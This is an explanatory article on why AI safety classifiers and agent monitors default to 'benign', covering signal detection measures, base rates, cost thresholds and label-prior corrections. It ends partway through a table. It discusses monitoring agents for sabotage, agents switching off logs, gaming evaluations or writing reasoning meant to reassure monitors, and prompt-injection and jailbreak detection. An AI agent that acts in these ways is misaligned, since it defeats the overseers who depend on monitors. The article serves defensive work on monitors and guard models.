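# When AI safety classifiers default to "benign", and what reasoning does to their vigilance

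## What does it mean for a safety classifier to default to benign?

A safety classifier is a model that labels an input, an output or an action as harmful or benign. Companies that offer chatbots use safety classifiers to block requests for dangerous help and answers that provide it. Companies that let AI systems write code or operate computers use classifiers to watch for sabotage. Many safety classifiers are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. These classifiers produce a label by generating words, much as a chatbot produces an answer.

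A safety classifier can miss a harmful case or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. It defaults to benign when it answers "benign" more often than is justified by the evidence, the base rate (the share of all cases that are harmful) and the consequences of each kind of error. A high number of misses does not establish this, because a classifier that cannot tell an attack from a homework question will also miss many attacks, and that problem needs a different fix.

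### Screening prompts, screening answers, watching agents

A guard model is a safety classifier that checks the prompts sent to a chatbot or the answers the chatbot gives. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls these tasks prompt classification and response classification. In prompt classification, the guard model sees only what the user wrote, which may be a plain request for something dangerous or a jailbreak (a prompt built to get a chatbot past its safety training). In response classification, it sees both the prompt and the answer but should judge only the answer. The correct labels for the prompt and the answer often differ, because a chatbot can give a harmless answer, such as a polite refusal, to a harmful prompt.

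Guard models do not always judge a response separately from its prompt. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, an "answer" that consisted of a single space, which is harmless after any prompt. The models were still judging the prompt, since the average probability they assigned to "safe" was 62 to 63% after a safe prompt and 16 to 29% after an unsafe one.

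A monitor is a safety classifier that reads the record of an AI agent's work and checks it for sabotage or other misbehaviour. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by running code and editing files. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on a version of the monitor's job. In the simpler set-up, the instructions give the model the role of a "rigorous safety auditor", supply the task and the response, and require one true-or-false field. The misbehaviour in the benchmark's 3,010 cases includes insecure code, answers changed to match a user's wrong hint, and ways of gaming an evaluation.

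In all these jobs, the model reads its instructions, often with a policy that lists what counts as harmful, and then the case. If reasoning is on, it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict; otherwise it gives the verdict immediately. The verdict is a label word such as "safe" or "unsafe". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it produces one, so the label comes with a score.

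Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, read that score directly. They end the text with a blank classification field, placed after the model's reasoning when reasoning is on, and look up the probabilities that the model would fill it with "Safe" or "Unsafe". Then they rescale the two probabilities to add up to one, so that 0.72 for "Safe" and 0.24 for "Unsafe" become a harm score of 0.25. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, score Llama Guard 3 by subtracting the logarithm of the "safe" probability from that of the "unsafe" one. This score is zero when the two are equally likely, and it puts cases in the same order as the rescaled probability.

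### Counting the errors

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier labels benign. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, or one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of benign cases that it labels harmful. Because the miss rate is calculated only from harmful cases and the false alarm rate only from benign ones, neither can be inferred from the other. A classifier can reduce either rate to zero by giving every case the same label.

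The threshold is the score above which a case gets flagged. A model that only outputs its more likely label still has a threshold, at a probability of 0.5, even if nobody chose it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more benign ones. Plotting recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the point where the classifier flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. Guessing gives a straight diagonal between those points, and a good classifier's curve lies well above it. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

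Comparing two classifiers at their default thresholds is a poor test because, as Mishra and colleagues point out, any monitor catches more by flagging more. Testers usually compare recall at a fixed false alarm rate instead. They set each threshold so that the classifier flags only a chosen share of benign cases, often 1%, and then compare the share of harmful cases each one catches.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. Chegini and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to classify unsafe text. With reasoning on and the threshold at its default, it caught 76.9% of the unsafe text across nine test sets and flagged 15.3% of the safe text. When they raised the threshold until it flagged only 1% of the safe text, it caught just 13.8% of the unsafe text. With reasoning off, the same trained model caught 40.0% at that false alarm rate, even though reasoning had made the classifiers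 more accurate overall.

This measure also needs fine-grained scores. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, a model built to reason, to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and used that number as the score. On several test sets, the model caught no harmful cases at a 1% false alarm rate. The likely cause is that stated confidence comes in a few coarse steps, so no threshold separates the last few benign cases from the harmful ones.

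### Ability and leaning

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint or ambiguous signals, separates how well a judge can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily it gives one answer. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard calculations. The theory treats each case as producing some amount of evidence of harm. Benign cases scatter around a low value and harmful cases around a higher one, and the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the judge can tell the groups apart. It is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, measures how far the judge leans towards one answer. It is the position of the threshold for calling a case harmful, relative to the midpoint between the two centres.

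Both follow from the two error rates:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84.1%) is 1. When harm is the signal, a positive c means the classifier leans towards "benign", and a negative c means it leans towards "harmful".

Suppose a classifier with a d′ of 2 scores 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign cases, with the benign scores centred at 0 and the harmful scores at 2. With a neutral threshold halfway between them, at 1.0, the classifier catches 84.1% of the harmful cases and raises false alarms on 15.9% of the benign ones. If the threshold moves up to 1.8 and nothing else changes, it catches only 57.9% of the harmful cases, with 3.6% false alarms. A weaker classifier with a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold of 0.5 catches 69.1%, with 30.9% false alarms.

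| Classifier | d′ | Threshold | c | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, neutral | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 841 | 159 | 159 |
| Able, leaning to benign | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 579 | 421 | 36 |
| Weak, neutral | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 691 | 309 | 309 |

The stronger model with the high threshold misses 112 more attacks than the weak one. It also makes fewer errors in total, 457 against 618, so ranking the two by accuracy would put it first and hide the problem. Its misses come from its bias toward benign, which is easy to fix. With its threshold lowered to 0.5, it catches 93.3% of the attacks and raises as many false alarms as the weak classifier. When both are held to a 1% false alarm rate, the stronger model catches 37% of the attacks and the weak one 9%. Changing the threshold can't help the weak classifier as much, because it needs better training or a better underlying model.

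Whether a threshold of 1.8 means the classifier defaults to benign depends on where it is used. If harmful and benign cases are equally common and misses are as bad as false alarms, the best threshold is the midpoint, and 1.8 is far too high. A threshold that high may be right where attacks are rare.

Measurements on real models suggest that d′ and c can move separately. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) treated a chatbot's refusal as its way of flagging a request. They computed d′ and c for 13 models under different system prompts, the developer's standing instructions that precede the user's message. Average c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and it shifted in the same direction for all 13 models. Average d′ changed much less, and the direction varied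 from model to model. Three of the models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the finding rests mostly on the ten open models. Refusal is also only a stand-in for labelling, since a model may recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

Two models can be about equally accurate but err in opposite directions. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models judge whether a situation calls for action. On a test of when to call a software tool, two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time, whether or not it was needed. The researchers also retrained four models so that their criterion shifted with no significant change in sensitivity, which is direct evidence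 that the two are separate.

The worked example assumes that harmful and benign cases have the same spread, but *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports unequal spreads in every model it examined. When the spreads differ, the d′ calculated from a single threshold changes as the threshold moves, even if the model's ability stays the same. A fall in measured sensitivity can therefore result from a shift in the threshold, so the whole ROC curve is safer evidence than any one point on it.

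### Telling a lean from an inability

The most direct test of whether a classifier defaults to benign is to vary its decision threshold. If harmful cases score higher than benign ones but still fall below the threshold, the classifier can tell them apart but is biased toward benign. If the scores overlap completely, changing the threshold won't help.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports pilot work outside safety in which four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Under every version of the instructions, each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings nevertheless separated the two kinds of message fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the instructions, even though it labelled nearly all of them human. For GPT-5.4-mini the area under the curve was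 0.20 to 0.34, well below chance, which means it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. A bias toward answering "human" cannot explain that reversal, because it shifts the threshold for every message alike. Lowering the threshold would therefore not fix a safety classifier with the same fault.

The results of a sweep depend on the cases in it. If the harmful examples are full of words like "bomb" and the benign ones are about gardening, a classifier that merely reacts to alarming words will score well. Matched pairs address this problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose training data match every subcategory of harm with benign examples that share its topic and much of its vocabulary and differ only in intent or framing. The benign examples use settings such as journalism or clinical work, where people ask about dangerous things for good reasons.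 For agents, Yang and colleagues paired each of 1,505 misbehaving responses with a benign response to the same task, for instance an insecure and a secure program written to the same specification.

Pairs help most when the tester looks at the scores as well as the labels. Suppose a classifier labels both members of a pair benign. If it gave the harmful one a clearly higher score, it detected the difference, but the threshold was too high. If the scores are about equal, it failed to detect what makes that one harmful. Dong and colleagues use the same reasoning to separate models that don't take the situation into account from models that do but are too permissive.

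Yang and colleagues worked from labels, without scores. Across the 22 models, those with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (a correlation of −0.54), as they would if the models differed in leaning. But the correlation is only moderate, and many models did worse than another model on both rates, which is a difference in ability. On answers changed to fit a user's hint, miss rates were high and false alarm rates low. That looks like a lean towards benign, but labels alone can't show how many of those misses a lower threshold would catch.

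Leanings can also shift in directions that the instructions do not suggest. In a longer version of the prompt, Yang and colleagues required the monitor to quote its evidence and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient. Even so, on open violations of safety rules the monitors missed less and raised far more false alarms, perhaps because text about a violation is easy to find and quote.

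Another test is to swap or rename the labels. Language models can have a label prior, which is a preference for a particular label word, regardless of its meaning, before they take the input into account. A classifier that leans towards benign will tend to answer "no" to "Is this request harmful?" and "yes" to "Is this request harmless?", while one that just favours the word "no" will answer "no" to both.

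Dong and colleagues ran this test on 16 models by asking whether using a tool was "a wise choice" and, in one reversed wording, whether it was "a mistake". Most models had looked reluctant to act. For four of them, three from the Qwen3.5 family and GLM-4-32B, the apparent reluctance was almost entirely a tendency to answer "No" however the question was worded. The other twelve stayed reluctant after correcting for this tendency. Phrasing can therefore create an apparent lean, though it usually wasn't the explanation in this sample.

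The wording of the policy can also change the verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which an agent tries to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. A Claude Haiku model labelled this unsafe when the policy said "must not" and safe when it said "is prohibited from", though the case and the rule were the same. One flipped verdict doesn't show that a classifier favours either label, but it is a reason to test the classifier under several wordings before drawing conclusions about its threshold.

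The last test is to give the classifier an input with no content. Liu and colleagues sent guard models a prompt that was a single space and recorded the probability each assigned to "safe". It was 90.5% for Llama Guard 3, 99.5% for WildGuard and 29.4% for Aegis-Guard-Defensive. Since the input was the same, the differences come from the models and their instructions.

A blank prompt is harmless, so giving it a 99.5% probability of "safe" is not in itself an error. That figure is the model's starting point, which matters only if evidence fails to shift it. When the input was the single word "unsafe", the probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2% in the original Llama Guard, but only from 99.5% to 92.0% in WildGuard. Yet WildGuard was the best in the group at classifying jailbreak prompts. A strong initial preference for "safe" is a reason to check for missed harmful content, but not proof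 that there is any.

### The judge's reasoning and the agent's reasoning

"Reasoning" can refer to two things in this field. One is the reasoning a safety classifier, or monitor, may write before its verdict, and the subject here is how that affects the verdict. The other is the reasoning that the agent under examination may have written while it worked. For the monitor, that text is evidence, and it may be candid, incomplete or written to reassure. A monitor can read pages of an agent's reasoning without writing any of its own, or it can write its own reasoning after seeing only a list of the agent's actions. When a study reports that "reasoning" helped or hurt detection, it is worth checking whether that means the monitor's or the agent's.

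*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models act as overseers and check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation either met all the user's requirements or broke exactly one. The study also varied what the overseers were told about how the recommending model had supposedly done its work, from nothing to a claim that the model had double-checked the requirement that the recommendation broke.

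Confident accounts did not make overseers miss more errors. Overseers caught 99% of the bad recommendations without an account and all of them with the most elaborate one, but they also rejected far more good recommendations. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. Sensitivity did not fall (it was 2.42 without an account and 2.68 with the most elaborate one), but the criterion went from −0.94 to −1.58, a further lean towards rejection. Accuracy fell because the overseers had become more suspicious, though the accuracy figures alone would suggest that they had become worse at spotting errors.

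The effect was concentrated in three open models, and two Claude Opus models showed almost no effect. Adding the restaurant's name to each review cut the odds of a false alarm to about a third. The experiment made detection easy, since the review that exposed the error was always visible. The accounts also came from templates rather than from a model doing the task. The experiment doesn't show how an agent's reasoning affects a monitor when the harm is well hidden.

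## When is it right to expect innocence?

Most requests that look alarming are harmless. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. The test set included 872 harmless prompts on security topics from public collections, and 23% of these contained words typical of attacks, such as "disregard" and "directives". The simplest detector assigned an 85% probability of attack to a request for help writing instructions that would resist such attacks. There is therefore good reason to expect innocence, but it is harder to decide how much that expectation should weigh against the evidence in a particular case.

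### Weighing evidence against rarity

Bayes' rule gives the exact answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of harm are the probability that a case is harmful divided by the probability that it is benign. The prior odds come from the base rate alone, before the classifier reads the case. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the case is harmful than if it is benign. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

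Suppose one agent run in 10,000 involves sabotage, and a monitor sees that an agent has switched off a log, which is 1,000 times more likely in a run with sabotage than in an honest one. The prior odds of sabotage are 1 to 9,999, so the posterior odds are 1,000 to 9,999, or about 1 to 10, and the probability of sabotage is about 9%. Counting cases gives the same answer. If every saboteur switches off the log and one honest agent in 1,000 does too, then in 10,000 runs, one saboteur and about ten honest agents will switch it off.

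A calibrated monitor, whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies, would give this case a 9% probability of sabotage after taking the evidence into account. If it then reports the more likely label, it will answer "benign" and be right in ten out of eleven such cases. Under that rule, it would raise an alarm only if the evidence were more than 9,999 times more likely under sabotage than under benign behavior.

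A flag is also evidence, so the same arithmetic shows how far to trust it. Its likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false alarm rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict from an agent's early steps that it will later act unethically. It gives the example of a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate. If 8 of 100 cases are harmful, the detector correctly flags about seven and wrongly flags about nine, so only 44% of its flags are right. The 8% is an estimate of the share of chatbot prompts that are malicious, which the benchmark uses as the nearest available stand-in for misbehaviour by agents. The true rate for agents could be very different.

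The rarer attacks are, the less likely a flag is to be right. A flag from Shire and Kim's most accurate detector multiplies the odds of an attack by about 75. If one prompt in ten were an attack, 89% of the detector's flags would be right, but if one in 1,000 were, only 7% would be. Computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a system that detects break-ins.

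### From a probability to a verdict

A 9% probability of sabotage is not enough to determine what the monitor should do. Elkan (2001) pointed out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be best to act as if one label were true even when the other is more probable. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The rule follows from comparing expected costs. If p is the probability of harm, flagging the case costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm) on average, and clearing it costs p × C(miss). Flagging is cheaper when

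p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any case where the probability of sabotage is above 1/101, or about 1%. The case with the disabled log is far above that threshold, at 9%. Of every eleven such cases, ten are honest and one is sabotage. Flagging all eleven produces ten false alarms, while clearing them all misses one sabotage, which is as bad as 100 false alarms. The monitor should therefore raise the alarm even though the agent is probably innocent.

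So the monitor's estimate of 9% was correct, but its verdict was wrong because it used a cut-off of 50%, which is right only when the two kinds of error are equally harmful. Elkan notes that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so use this cut-off implicitly. When all classes but one are rare, C4.5, a well-known program for building decision trees, often reduces errors by pruning its tree down to a single rule that puts every case in the common class, which means labelling everything benign if that class is "benign".

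The harm done by a wrong decision also differs from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one brings a benefit of $20. Approving a payment earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. There is at least as much reason for a guard model to use different thresholds for insults and for instructions for making a pathogen. The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time if the flag only sends the case for review, but leaves the user without an answer if it blocks the prompt outright.

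These rules also show when the high threshold in the earlier worked example is justified. That classifier had a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1.8, well above the neutral point of 1.0. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, 1.8 is the best threshold when benign cases outnumber harmful ones by about five to one. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, benign cases have to outnumber harmful ones by about 500 to one for 1.8 to be the best threshold.

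If one case in 10,000 is harmful and a miss still counts as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold rises to 3.3, and the classifier catches only about 10% of attacks. Moving the threshold back to the neutral point would catch 84%, but it would also raise nearly 1,600 false alarms for every attack that arrives. A classifier of limited ability can therefore miss 90% of attacks even when its threshold is the best one available.

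We face the same choice with real monitors. In *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the harmful cases and raised essentially no false alarms. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, missed only 14%, but if 8% of cases were harmful, only 35% of its flags would be right. Over 1,000 cases at that rate, Gemma would catch about 14 more harmful ones than GPT-5.4 and raise about 130 false alarms. It is the better monitor only if a miss is at least roughly ten times as bad as a false alarm. If one case in 1,000 were harmful, a miss would have to be more than 800 times as bad.

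### Correcting for a changed base rate

Benchmarks usually contain far more harm than real traffic, because a tester needs plenty of harmful cases to measure a miss rate. When half the cases are harmful, the prior odds are even, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives a 99.9% probability of harm. The same evidence gives 9% when harm occurs once in 10,000 cases. Recall and the false alarm rate can carry over from a benchmark to deployment if the cases are of similar kinds, but accuracy and precision (the share of flags that are right) can't, because they depend on how common harm is.

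Even the ranking of classifiers can change with the share of harmful inputs. *Baszta* (2026), a report on a safety classifier for Polish, used one benchmark in which 43.7% of the cases were harmful and another in which all of them were. In earlier measurements on real Polish traffic, where only a few percent of inputs are harmful, a small Qwen3Guard model had a precision of 11.4% and Bielik Guard had 77.7%. A classifier that flags freely does well on the benchmarks but badly on real traffic.

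The mix also varies between kinds of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) therefore multiplies a model's failure rate in each category by how often that category appears in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A 1% failure rate matters much more for a common kind of request than for a rare one.

A known change in the base rate has an exact correction. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), set it out for any number of classes. For two classes, let p be the classifier's probability of harm, b the base rate in its training data and b′ the base rate where it is now in use. The corrected probability is

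p′ = p(b′/b) / [p(b′/b) + (1 − p)(1 − b′)/(1 − b)]

With p at 99.9%, b at 50% and b′ at 0.01%, this gives 9%, the same as working from the evidence directly. The correction never changes which of two cases looks more suspicious, so recall at a fixed false alarm rate stays the same. It only changes what the scores mean, and therefore where the threshold should be.

When the new base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the unlabelled cases. They start with the training base rate, use it to correct the classifier's probability for every case, and take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate. They repeat this until the estimate stops changing. They tested the method on artificial data, with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up 10% of the new cases, the method estimated 14.7% on average, and accuracy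 rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true rate would have given 94.0%. But an overestimate of almost five percentage points would be useless if the true rate were 0.01%. Measuring a rate that low by hand would also be slow, because a random sample of 10,000 cases would contain about one harmful case.

The correction also assumes that only the proportions of harmful and benign cases have changed, and that cases of each kind still resemble those in training. Attackers have a strong incentive to produce harmful cases that differ from the training examples, and ordinary users may produce benign ones that differ too. Shire and Kim's best detector wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless security prompts from one public collection, 18% from another and 37% from a third. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence of harm in the third collection than in the first, and adjusting for the base rate cannot fix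 that.

### How rarity affects human searchers

People also adjust to rarity, and they miss more as a result. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people searching images miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When at most 10% of the images contain a target, untrained searchers in the laboratory can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

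Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening workload of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

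False alarms, by contrast, fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be chance. Taken at face value, the error rates give a criterion of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, a shift towards answering "healthy". They also give a d′ of 1.79 in the laboratory and 1.37 in the clinic, so readers may also have been less able to distinguish disease from health in the clinic. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the rarity of disease, because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers.

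Evans and colleagues think the habit is usually sensible but may serve people badly in screening. By a rough calculation from their figures, if three in every 1,000 women have cancer, the clinic's error rates would lead to about five more missed cancers per 10,000 women than the laboratory's, but about 700 fewer false alarms. The clinic's habit is therefore worth having only if a missed cancer is less than about 130 times as bad as a false alarm.

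Detection depends on how rare each kind of target is, as well as on how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind these figures, found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency.

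Low prevalence doesn't always increase misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. A shift in threshold should matter less when targets stand out. Rarity can also have the opposite effect, since people sometimes widen their idea of what counts as a target when clear examples become scarce. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines whether feedback determines which of the two effects occurs.

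Some of the reasons people miss rare targets have no obvious counterpart in software. People stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and some of their misses are hasty answers that they correct when they get the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention.

### Evidence from language models

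No published study appears to have tested whether safety classifiers, like people, miss more harmful cases when harm is rarer, by giving them the same harmful cases in streams that differ only in how rare harm is. The closest visual experiment looked for a different human error, overlooking further targets after finding one. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) asked a Claude model and GPT-5.5 to count the targets in an image and found no sign of this error. As the number of targets grew, the models wrote more reasoning and stayed accurate.

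A classifier that judges each case in a fresh context isn't affected by a long run of harmless cases, but it can still learn from its training data that unsafe cases are rare. *TWGuard* (2026) compared two versions of a guard model for Taiwan, one trained on data with the natural 7.2% share of unsafe cases and the other on balanced data. The first raised fewer false alarms and had slightly lower recall, which is consistent with it having learned the base rate. It also ranked cases slightly better overall, so its lower recall doesn't indicate a weaker model.

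A developer can also state the base rate in the prompt, but models may not give it the right weight. *CogBias* (2026) cites an older finding that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. Neglecting the rarity of harm would produce false alarms, the opposite of a default to benign. In the pilot work on telling AI-written messages from human ones, Laubrock compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Judged against Bayes' rule, the models gave a stated base rate too little weight before post-training and, in five of six model families, too much afterwards. A safety classifier that gave base rates too much weight would clear too many cases when told that attacks are rare. But the size of the effect depended on the model and the wording, and nobody has shown that it carries over to judgments of harm.

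Earlier cases in the same context may also lead a monitor to expect innocence. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment by Temkit in which the positive or negative slant of earlier turns in a conversation shifted how 12 models judged a fixed item, especially when they were unsure about it. A monitor that reviews a long run of harmless actions in one conversation might drift in a similar way. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the mix of labels among the examples in a judge's prompt skews its verdicts only towards being too favourable.

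A classifier's accuracy can depend as much on what kind of problem it expects as on how often it expects one. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) had language models look for hidden intentions in other models' outputs, with and without being told which kind to look for. Without that information, o3's miss rate rose from 22% to 52%, while Claude Opus 4's false alarm rate rose from 15% to 66%.

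## Why do language models favour one label before reading the case?

Most cases are harmless, so a safety classifier can have good reason to favour "benign". It can also have a label prior unrelated to harm, for instance because one label word is more common than the other in ordinary text. This preference can look like a default to "benign", but in some models it makes false alarms more likely instead.

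### How the preference enters the verdict

A classifier's verdict depends on the probabilities that the model gives to the label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Each of those depends partly on the case and partly on how readily the model produces that word after any text in the same format. In the simplest picture, the two parts add up on a logarithmic scale:

log odds of "unsafe" = evidence from the case + label prior

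The label prior is the same for every case. If it is −2 in log-odds, it multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 0.14. A case whose content would justify an 80% probability of harm then gets 35%, so a classifier that reports the more likely label answers "safe".

Real models can behave much like this. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on sorting film reviews into positive and negative. With one prompt, GPT-3 often gave "Positive" a high probability even for negative reviews, so a 50% cut-off mislabelled many of them. With a 68% cut-off, it was right 94% of the time. The model could tell the two kinds of review apart, and the prompt had only shifted its scores towards "Positive".

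### Where the preference comes from

Word frequency is one source of this bias. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3 sort entries into 14 equally represented topics. The model answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and it tended to favour topics with more common names (a correlation of 0.67). "Safe" is a much more common word than "unsafe", so frequency alone would push a classifier with those labels towards the benign answer.

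The yes-or-no format also biases models' answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neutral questions, with options A and B, to yes-or-no versions of the same questions. In English, the yes-or-no versions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found a moderate bias towards "No" in 12 open models, on questions where "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. This bias adds misses when a classifier is asked whether an agent's log shows sabotage, and false alarms when it is asked whether the log is clean.

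The examples in a prompt can also bias a model towards one label. When a prompt showed GPT-3 three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, because it favoured the label it had seen last. Reordering the same four examples could raise a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54% to 93%. An uneven mix of labels may do less harm than these results suggest. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) gave later models eight examples for each of 197 two-label tasks and found that the mix had little effect unless the rarer label appeared at most once. But a developer who wanted the examples to reflect how rare attacks are would include at most one attack.

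The length of a label also affects how likely a model is to choose it. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer labels tend to be less probable. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, but *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows that this overcorrects when the later tokens are easy to guess. Suppose a model gives the single token "safe" a probability of 0.50 and splits "unsafe" into "un", with a probability of 0.30, and "safe", which follows with a probability of 0.98. The product for "unsafe" is 0.29, so the model chooses "safe", but the geometric mean is 0.54, which changes the answer for the same case to "unsafe".

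Finally, a classifier can pick up a preference from its fine-tuning data. *Calibration in Deep Learning*, a survey by Wang (2023), says that when one class dominates the training set, a model may become overconfident in that class and less certain about the rare one. Unlike a preference that comes from word frequency, this one can reflect how rare harm is, but it becomes inaccurate when the proportion of harmful cases in deployment differs from that in training.

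### Three corrections

Researchers have proposed several ways to remove a label prior without labelled data, including contextual calibration, prior matching and batch calibration. In contextual and batch calibration, "calibration" means correcting for the model's existing preference for a label, not making its probabilities match observed frequencies.

Contextual calibration, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, measures the preference on an input with no content, such as "N/A", and divides it out:

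corrected score of a label = P(label | case) / P(label | empty input)

The method then rescales the corrected scores to add up to one. In one example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being a positive review. Dividing by that figure effectively moves the cut-off from 50% to 61.8%. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. It assumes that an unbiased model would give all labels equal probabilities for an empty input.

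Prior matching uses a set of real, unlabelled cases. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, multiply the probability of each label by a weight and rescale:

corrected P(label | case) = weight × P(label | case) / sum of the same product over all labels

They choose the weights so that each label's average corrected probability equals its true share of the cases, or an equal share if there is no reason to expect otherwise. This raised the average accuracy of FlanT5, a Google model, on film reviews from 85.4% to 93.1% across many prompts and label words. The best possible weights, found using the correct labels, gave 93.5%.

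Batch calibration is simpler. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, treat the average probability of each label over a batch of cases as the bias and divide by it:

corrected score of a label = P(label | case) / average P(label) over the batch

About ten unlabelled cases were enough for good results. Across 13 language tasks, the method raised the mean accuracy of the smaller of two PaLM 2 models from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. Dividing out the average amounts to assuming that the labels are about equally common.

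With two labels, each of these corrections is equivalent to moving the threshold. If the same correction applies to every case, it does not change recall at a fixed false alarm rate, and the same is true of the correction for a changed base rate.

### What goes wrong when attacks are rare

Suppose a guard model screens 1,000 prompts: 10 attacks, 200 harmless prompts on alarming topics and 790 ordinary ones. It gives them harm probabilities of 60%, 10% and 1% respectively, and it gives an empty prompt 5%. With a cut-off of 50%, it flags only the ten attacks. The table shows how the corrections change these probabilities.

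| Prompts | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | Matched to a 50% share | Matched to the true 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
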